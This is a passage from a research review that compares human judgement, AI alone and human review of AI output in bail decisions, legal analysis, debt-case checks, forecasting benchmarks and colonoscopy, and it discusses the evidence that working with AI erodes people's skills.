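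Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, did no better in the same role. It decided each case alone from the facts behind the score and also imposed much more unnecessary bail than the judge. The model is old and had only about a dozen facts to work from, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file. The trial covers one county, and the analysis used interim data from about 40% of the cases enrolled.

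### Two studies that favour the algorithm

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained an algorithm on past bail cases from New York City and simulated letting it choose whom to jail. If it had jailed as many people as the judges did, misconduct by released defendants would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in misconduct.

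The simulation depended on differences between judges. Some were much more lenient than others, though they handled similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm pick some of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results with that judge's. These people had all actually been released, so their outcomes were known. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data, and concluded that a key problem is that judges treat irrelevant details as informative.

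In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what happens when judges can reject an algorithm's advice, which a simulation leaves out. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had been seeing risk scores for years. The judges released 54% of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

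On average, these overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random.

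To estimate what the algorithm would have achieved, the researchers took everyone below a given risk score and compared judges who released different shares of them. They extended the trend to a judge who releases all of them, and repeated this for each score. The estimate relies heavily on this extrapolation and on the near-random assignment of judges. When the researchers instead assumed either the best or the worst about every detained person, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

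The better judges were no more experienced than the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

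A court would have difficulty letting only its best judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with more than three years of data. A court with fewer cases would have even less chance of identifying them.

### Why the bail studies disagree

Only the Dane County trial directly compares exclusion with review. Kleinberg and colleagues compared exclusion with AI alone, since the judges they studied had not used the algorithm. Every judge in Angelova's study saw the score, so that study compares human review with AI alone and cannot show whether the judges would have done better or worse without the score.

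The studies also differ in whether they hold the number of people detained fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Kleinberg and Angelova made the algorithm match the judges' release rate, which tests only how well it ranks people by risk. An invented example shows how the same algorithm could do worse than a judge in the first comparison and better in the second. Police arrest 100 people, of whom 25 would commit a new crime if released without bail.

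| Who decides | Bail demands | Unnecessary bail | New crimes after release | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Algorithm at its own cut-off | 36 | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 25 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

The algorithm ranks people slightly better than the judge does, but recommends bail too often. Dane County's score may also recommend bail too often, in which case a more lenient cut-off could make it competitive with the judge. A court that tests a tool only at the supplier's cut-off could reject one that ranks people well, just because that cut-off is poorly chosen.

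The judges may also have had different information. In Angelova's city, they usually decided from a printed report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a prosecutor. The report listed every fact that the algorithm used, plus some that it didn't. The judges' information therefore probably overlapped heavily with the algorithm's, whereas judges who learn more at the hearing have more to add. Amin and colleagues' model predicts that review will do badly when overlap is high.

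The algorithm's sophistication is a less convincing explanation. Angelova and colleagues found that the city's score, a simple points system, predicted misconduct almost as well as an algorithm like the one Kleinberg's team built. Dane County's score could still be worse than both.

Other work on New York's judges supports a more cautious version of Kleinberg's result. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of these judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This figure is a minimum, and Angelova's 90% comes from another city and concerns overrides, so the two don't conflict.

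### What a recommendation does besides inform

A recommendation can change a judge's behaviour without providing new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for instance, a judge who followed the official advice is presumably easier to defend than one who ignored it.

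Elections also seem to affect how judges use algorithmic advice, but in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The effect disappeared soon after the election. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference protected the judges more than the public. A court therefore can't assume that its reviewers will use advice better if they are scrutinized more closely.

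These effects are larger than is typical. Dyevre reviewed the research on pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that AI aids have so far had modest effects at most. A court that adopts a risk score and keeps its judges in charge should expect results close to those it had before. This limits both the danger and the benefit of having judges review the score, and makes the cost of the tool harder to justify.

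### Models and judges on questions of law

Bail decisions have a measurable outcome, although part of it is unobserved. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-5 with judges on a legal question that has no measurable outcome. In an invented case, a woman is severely injured in a car that her friend was driving, and her pain and suffering are valued at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law does not. The judge has to decide which state's law applies. Under Wyoming's rule, the law of the state where the accident happened applies. Under South Dakota's looser standard, the judge applies the law of the state most closely connected to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where the woman and her friend lived.

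In an earlier experiment, Klerman and Spamann gave this case to 61 US federal judges, who chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5, given the same documents, chose it in all 200 runs. These were 25 runs of each of eight versions of one dispute, so they show that GPT-5 was highly consistent on one problem, not that it solved 200 problems.

The law called for the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges may have thought it unjust to deny an injured person full compensation. They also note that South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some of these apparent errors may have been legitimate choices. Legal realists have long argued that judges who depart from a rule for moral or practical reasons help the law develop and keep its public acceptance.

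Their earlier study, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), raises the same problem. It gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic. Law students had done much the same, while the judges gave precedent less weight and favoured the sympathetic defendant. If following precedent is the test, the model did better than the judges, but so did the students, who would not be appointed as judges.

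People who want judges to apply rules strictly can read both experiments as a case for letting AI decide alone, while people who value discretion can read them as support for the court policies that forbid AI in judging. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what counts as an error. Neither experiment had judges work with a model's answer, so neither shows whether reviewing one would make judges stricter or whether they would ignore it.

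Consistency has at least improved quickly. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which older models changed their answers to up to half of the legal questions when asked them repeatedly. In the damages case, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. Only older models that don't reason before answering did slightly worse than the judges.

### Checking debt cases with an AI assistant

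Some legal work consists of checks with definite answers, such as whether a creditor filed a claim in time. Worledge and colleagues ran an experiment on this kind of work as part of their study of Los Angeles debt cases. They built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks a file against seven legal requirements and links each conclusion to the passages it relies on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, and had up to ten minutes per case.

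| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
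| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it, and about a quarter faster. They also did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though that advantage was not statistically significant. Students without the assistant were the least accurate on every requirement.

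The student reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. Based on the accuracy figures, roughly 100 of about 1,400 recommendations were wrong, so the students must have corrected more than 50. But they still made about 90 errors. Fewer than 50 of these can have come from accepting a wrong recommendation, so 40 or more must have come from rejecting a correct one. Review therefore improved on the AI only slightly, because these new errors offset much of the gain from the corrections.

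Severe errors did not increase with AI. In 11 reviews, the case had a defect that should have blocked the judgment altogether. Students working alone rejected eight of these, and students with AI rejected nine. When the creditor had asked for too much money, students caught the error in 11 of 18 reviews without AI and 17 of 18 with it. These numbers are small, but they run opposite to Skitka's flight simulation, where people with an automated aid missed more events. Both groups missed three of the six gaps in the record of who had owned the debt, so the assistant gave no visible help there.

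The linked passages may explain why review worked here. Finding the date of last payment in a 55-page file is slow, but checking it on a highlighted line takes seconds. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which ordinary explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while checkable evidence made them rely on it less. The step-by-step reasoning that failed to protect the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study was an ordinary explanation, with nothing to look up. The debt study had no version without the links, though, so it can't show how much they contributed.

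It is uncertain whether the court would gain as much. Its attorneys are more experienced than law students but have less time for each case and don't use the study's checklist. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none, although six had a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Because the court missed all six, the assistant could help it more than it helped the students. But hurried staff could accept the assistant's conclusions without opening the links. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court, which should show whether staff check less as they get used to the assistant.

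The answer key was also imperfect. It came from the majority view of three law students who had annotated each file, and these annotators agreed only 88% of the time on the date of last payment and the filing deadline. Students using the AI matched the key on 88% of cases, so some of their "errors" are probably disagreements about the file rather than mistakes.

### Drafting and analysis

Lawyers also write letters, contracts and memos, which a reviewer has to judge for quality as well as correctness. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of such work using OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent, a legal tool that retrieves real legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each of the 127 law students did six tasks, two without AI and two with each tool, in a random arrangement (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

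Both tools significantly improved work quality, and productivity rose by roughly 30% to more than 100%, depending on the task. An earlier trial with GPT-4 and 59 law students, summarised by Worledge and colleagues, found large time savings but little or no change in quality. The difference suggests that the case against excluding AI from legal drafting grew stronger within a couple of years. However, the later trial did not grade the tools' unedited output, so it is unclear whether the students improved on it.

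More AI involvement does not always help. Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better. A court that introduces summaries risks the software leaving out something important, and this experiment suggests that the summaries may not make its work faster or better.

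In Schwarcz's trial, work done with o1-preview contained some invented material, while work done with Vincent contained about as much as work done without AI. Vincent bases its answers on real sources, which seems to have removed a risk that the students' own checking did not.

### Invented citations in court filings

Outside experiments, the best-known failures of review in law are court filings that cite cases an AI made up. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. By November 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court cases involving invented material, and the number has kept growing.

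When a lawyer signs a filing that cites nonexistent cases, review has clearly failed. The lawyer has a professional duty to check the citations, can be punished for neglecting it, and can confirm whether a case exists in a minute or two. Most people who review AI output have weaker incentives to check it, and the checking is harder. But many entries in the database come from people who represented themselves, and no lawyer reviewed those filings. They show what happens when people without legal training use AI, and should not count as failures of professional review.

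Even a complete count of lawyers' bad filings would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Five hundred bad filings would be one in 200 if lawyers had prepared 100,000 with AI, but one in 20,000 if they had prepared 10 million. A rising count could mean that lawyers have become careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have started looking for errors.

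The count also misses invented citations that neither the lawyer nor the court caught, and those that the lawyer deleted from a draft. The second group, where review worked, could be very large. Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which language models made things up in 58% to 88% of their answers to legal queries. Current models do this far less, but if early drafts had similar error rates, lawyers must have removed a great many invented cases for each one they filed.

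To measure how well lawyers review AI output, a court could take a random sample of filings, ask the lawyers which ones they drafted with AI, and check every citation in all of them. The filings written without AI would provide a baseline, since lawyers have always made some citation errors.

Banning AI from drafting would prevent invented citations if lawyers obeyed, but it would also give up the gains in Schwarcz's trial. Software that looks up every citation in a database of real cases could catch most invented citations while giving up much less of those gains. It would not catch a real case cited for something the court never decided. A reviewer can find that error only by reading the case.

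## Scored forecasts by people, by AI and by both together

Forecasts are easier to score than bail decisions or answers to questions of law, because the outcome becomes known whatever anyone predicted, and researchers don't need an expert panel to settle which answer was right. For example, everyone finds out whether a central bank cut interest rates in September. A person, an AI and a person using the AI can all answer the same question in advance, and researchers can score all three when the result comes in.

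Live forecasts are also better evidence than tests on past events, because an AI can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Some researchers test models on past events to save time, but the model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a search. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which telling a model to forget what it knew about later events did not reproduce real ignorance.

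### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually use the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Researchers average this score over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. A person who believes the chance is 80% can expect an average of 0.16 by answering 80% and 0.20 by answering 100%.

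### People with a forecasting assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked online participants to forecast six numbers that would become known at the end of December, such as how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean that month. The analysis covers 991 people, each randomly assigned one of three chatbots. The first was GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The second was the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The third, for the control group, was an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

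The questions asked for numbers, so the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the outcome. They divided this distance by the spread of the control group's errors so that they could average across questions.

| Chatbot | Average error, six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
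| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both assistants cut the error significantly, by 24% and 28%, but one question changed their ranking. It asked for the computing power of the bitcoin network, an enormous number, and many participants may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. People with the overconfident assistant gave much higher numbers and so came closer. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant cut the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers chose to drop the question after seeing the data, so the second comparison is weaker evidence than the first.

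Oddly, the overconfident assistant still helped its users. When the researchers asked it the questions directly, it overestimated the Mediterranean crossings by 471% and the number of commercial flights by 46%. Its users can't simply have copied such numbers, since they did about as well as the control group on the first question and much better on the second. Perhaps discussing a question with a capable model helps even if its estimate is bad.

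The experiment provides little evidence about excluding AI, because every participant had a chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues say they could not rule out that the assistants did harm overall, though they think it unlikely. The model is also three years old and, unlike current forecasting systems, could not search the internet.

A newer test did include people without AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports on 77 people in Berkeley who forecast live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Participants discussed the questions in teams of three but forecast individually. Some teams had one of four language models, and Ming afterwards sorted their members by how they had used it.

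| Who forecast | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than people without it and far worse than AI alone. The nine who used the AI to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, judging first protected trainee teachers from wrong advice. The results may differ because Yan assigned the order at random, while Ming's participants chose how to work, and people who go to an AI for confirmation may be worse forecasters to begin with.

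I would not put much weight on these figures, one might say of any pilot, but this one has particular problems.

Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible because Brier scores are calculated from squared errors. Scores within most groups also vary much less than one would expect from ten questions each. Ming plans a larger replication.

### Where AI alone stands in late 2026

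*ForecastBench* (2024), a continuing test that began with 17 language models, provides the longest comparison with top forecasters. In its first round, superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best model 0.122 (lower is better), according to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026). *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still led in October 2025, but that the best model had improved to 0.101 under a revised scoring method.

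By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events. However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for differences in question difficulty. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

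Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally collaborate and update. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is sound because the benchmark compares AI with individuals working without their usual advantages.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters and many automated systems ("bots") answer the same new questions. It compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

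| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is well under 1% and could easily be chance.

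Choosing the right bots still matters. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

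Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on standard questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind the specialised systems. If an institution's staff are ordinary forecasters, AI alone is therefore probably more accurate on such questions than the staff would be without AI. Even the professionals' scores may not measure how well people forecast without AI, since many skilled forecasters now use language models in their research.

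Market prices are harder to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) recounts a start-up founder telling Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Such stories are weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell anyone.

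### Whether the AI copied people's forecasts

An AI that repeats a market price can score well without adding anything. ForecastBench makes this easy, because on market questions it shows every forecaster the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price. On the benchmark's index, higher scores are better and always answering 50% scores 50.

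| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the basic models' skill came from the market price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters each passed a test without the correction. An entry that only copied the price would not have passed, so there is some evidence that both added information of their own. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions, and they had also seen the prices.

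Other evidence suggests that AI forecasts rely heavily on markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI matched the market but, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that models' contribution beyond the price stayed near zero over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters contributed far more in the one round that included them.

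The Metaculus results are better evidence of independent skill, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bots can still read the news and may find market prices for similar events, but so can the professionals. An institution forecasting something that no market covers, such as how many staff will resign next year, should give more weight to tests in which the AI had no price to copy.

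### Averaging separate forecasts

An institution can combine human and AI judgement by having a person revise the AI's forecast or by averaging two forecasts made separately. Separate forecasts have an advantage because errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose a person and an AI each predict next month's applications to a benefits office and miss by about 10, so each has an average squared error of 100. Of this, 40 comes from causes that affect both forecasts, such as an outdated report, and 60 from causes that affect only one. The correlation between their errors is then 0.4.

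If the office averages the two forecasts, the shared part stays at 40, while the separate part falls from 60 to 30. The squared error drops to 70, even though neither forecaster is better than the other. More generally, when the AI's number gets a weight of w and the person's gets the rest, the squared error is

40 + 60(w² + (1 − w)²).

Now suppose the person sees the AI's number first and moves 80% of the way towards it.

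| How the office gets its forecast | Weight on the AI | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0% | 100 |
| AI alone | 100% | 100 |
| Average of separate forecasts | 50% | 70 |
| Person revises after seeing the AI's number | 80% | 80.8 |
| Average of the revised forecast and the AI's | 90% | 89.2 |

The revised forecast still beats either one alone, but the office has lost over a third of the possible gain. Averaging it with the AI's forecast makes things worse, because the person's forecast already includes the AI's. The correlation between the two has risen from 0.4 to 0.98, so a manager who takes their agreement as confirmation is committing correlation neglect. The office can't recover the loss unless it knows how far the person moved toward the AI's forecast. Moving exactly halfway would lose nothing, but people's reliance on AI varies too much to count on that.

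The example leaves out two effects of seeing the AI's output. Someone who has seen a plausible number may stop looking for evidence, and so add no information of their own. But a person who reads the AI's reasoning may also notice that it has the wrong date for an election, an error that averaging the forecasts can't detect. To get both the independent information and the error checking, the office can have the person record a forecast first, keep it, and only then discuss the AI's reasoning. The AI should not see the person's forecast either, since the assistant in Everett and colleagues' trial often repeated the doctors' diagnoses.

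Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment offers weak evidence that sharing an AI assistant can stop forecasters' errors from cancelling out. Without the bitcoin question, people who used the overconfident assistant had smaller individual errors than the control group, but the median of their forecasts had nearly twice the error of the control group's median (0.28 against 0.15). The median for people who used the superforecasting assistant had an error of only 0.11. The finding is fragile, because with the bitcoin question included, the median for people who used the overconfident assistant was the most accurate of the three.

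Averaging helps much less when the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between people's errors and those of GPT-5 models on real-world events. At that correlation, averaging would reduce the squared error in the example only from 100 to 98. When one forecaster is much better, averaging can also do worse than using that forecaster alone. Given the scores in Ming's pilot, an equal average of people's forecasts and the AI's would have beaten AI alone only if their errors were almost unrelated, which is implausible when the same unexpected events affect both. Giving the human forecast less weight might still have helped. *AIA Forecaster*, however, reports that averaging its system's forecasts with the market's beat the market alone, even though the system did worse than the market.

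Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method for yes-or-no decisions in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. No one reviews a wrong answer that the first person and the AI agree on. On six datasets, two of them geopolitical forecasts, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. Their analysis suggests that it beats both the vote and AI alone mainly when the AI is slightly more accurate than the people and makes different mistakes.

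This makes exclusion useful even when people are no better than the AI. An institution keeps the AI away from the human judgement so that the judgement can still add something when the two are combined. This takes more work than using AI alone, because somebody has to work through every question in full, and it fails if that person secretly asks a chatbot.

### Rare events with high stakes

Forecasting scores are least informative about the rare events that institutions fear most. Suppose a type of disaster happens in 1 case out of 100, and one forecaster always says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second underestimates the danger tenfold, but their average Brier scores differ by only 0.00008. It would take about 2,000 independent questions, with some 20 disasters among them, for the gap to reach twice its standard error. *AIA Forecaster* quotes a ForecastBench question on whether people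 would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion. The outcome of one such question provides little evidence of who is the better forecaster.

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which usually means traders consider the outcome nearly settled. Good Judgment complains that the benchmark has few of the new geopolitical situations and problems with little data that its clients ask about. Parity between AI and superforecasters on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well either would forecast a war or a bank run.

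Decisions also depend on conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the abilities that researchers still need to test in AI. A board considering a hospital merger wants to know how many patients will die if the hospitals merge and how many if they don't. Researchers can score only one of those forecasts, because only the chosen option produces an outcome. The bail studies had the same problem of missing outcomes.

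A more accurate forecast may not lead to a better result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery where AI made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered total sales. The Brier score also ignores the stakes of a forecast, so a missed disaster counts no more than a missed football result.

For such events, the disagreement between separate forecasts may be more useful than their average. If a person puts the chance of a dam failure at 10% and the AI puts it at 0.1%, the average is about 5%, which neither forecast supports. The office would need to have kept both numbers to know that it should order an engineer's inspection, which would cost little compared with the flood.

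## Studies of skill loss after working with AI

Keeping a person's judgement separate from the AI's is worthwhile only while the person can still judge well alone. Reviewing the AI's output requires the same ability, because a radiologist who can no longer find a tumour unaided can't tell when the software has missed one. If working with AI weakens this ability, human review could work well in a short trial but get worse over the following years. People might then need to do at least some of the work without AI to remain capable of checking the AI or replacing it.

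The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes operators' skills in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate what they can and leave a human operator to take over when the machine fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation, yet the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

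The best-known evidence comes from airline pilots. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual flying largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A reviewer needs these same abilities to check an AI's output. Not every tool has this effect. Margondai and colleagues also cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. But students using a calculator still decide what to calculate, whereas an AI that proposes a diagnosis does the work that the reviewer is supposed to check.

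### Three studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas and other growths. Hospitals already track how often each doctor finds adenomas, so researchers can compare detection rates before and after doctors start using AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on days without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

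Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which a doctor can measure during the procedure, instead of adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm. They found no significant change between the first phase and the last. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so the two results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

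A third study, by Okumura and colleagues (2025), followed one centre for three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that detection without AI did not decline there, and that doctors who already had high detection rates improved.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres in Poland | Three clinics in Norway | One centre |
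| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | Grouped by detection rate, not experience |
| Procedures | 1,443 without AI | 5,013 across three phases | More than 4,700 |
| Later work without AI | On AI-off days, while AI was in use on others | After AI had gone | Alongside AI, over three years |
| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% | No decline |

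### Whether the Polish doctors lost skill

With the AI on, the Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they used it, although this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen without any loss of skill.

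There is good reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed. On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. Procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age, sex and whether the patient had alarming symptoms. However, they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the adjustment may have missed important differences.

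The doctors may also have been in more of a hurry. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, and that the length of this inspection could significantly affect detection. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI.

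The decline was uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

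Critics also stress that doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after). Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The evidence is weaker than it looks because there were only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, and inattentive doctors would probably miss small growths first. Still, it suggests that any loss of skill harmed patients less than the headline figure implies.

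Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marks may search less actively when it is off, and could presumably recover the old habit quickly. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job when software reliably handles detection. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the software is missing or wrong.

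Budzyń's team replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They also cited a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills, which seems to conflict with Casner's finding that pilots retain those skills.

### How much loss the Norwegian trial could have missed

The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant change, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a loss of 3 or 4 points is quite possible. These doctors were also a weak test of dependence, because they detected no more with AI (26.7%) than without it (28.3%). Some of them may have largely ignored the software, in which case they would have been unlikely to come to depend on it.

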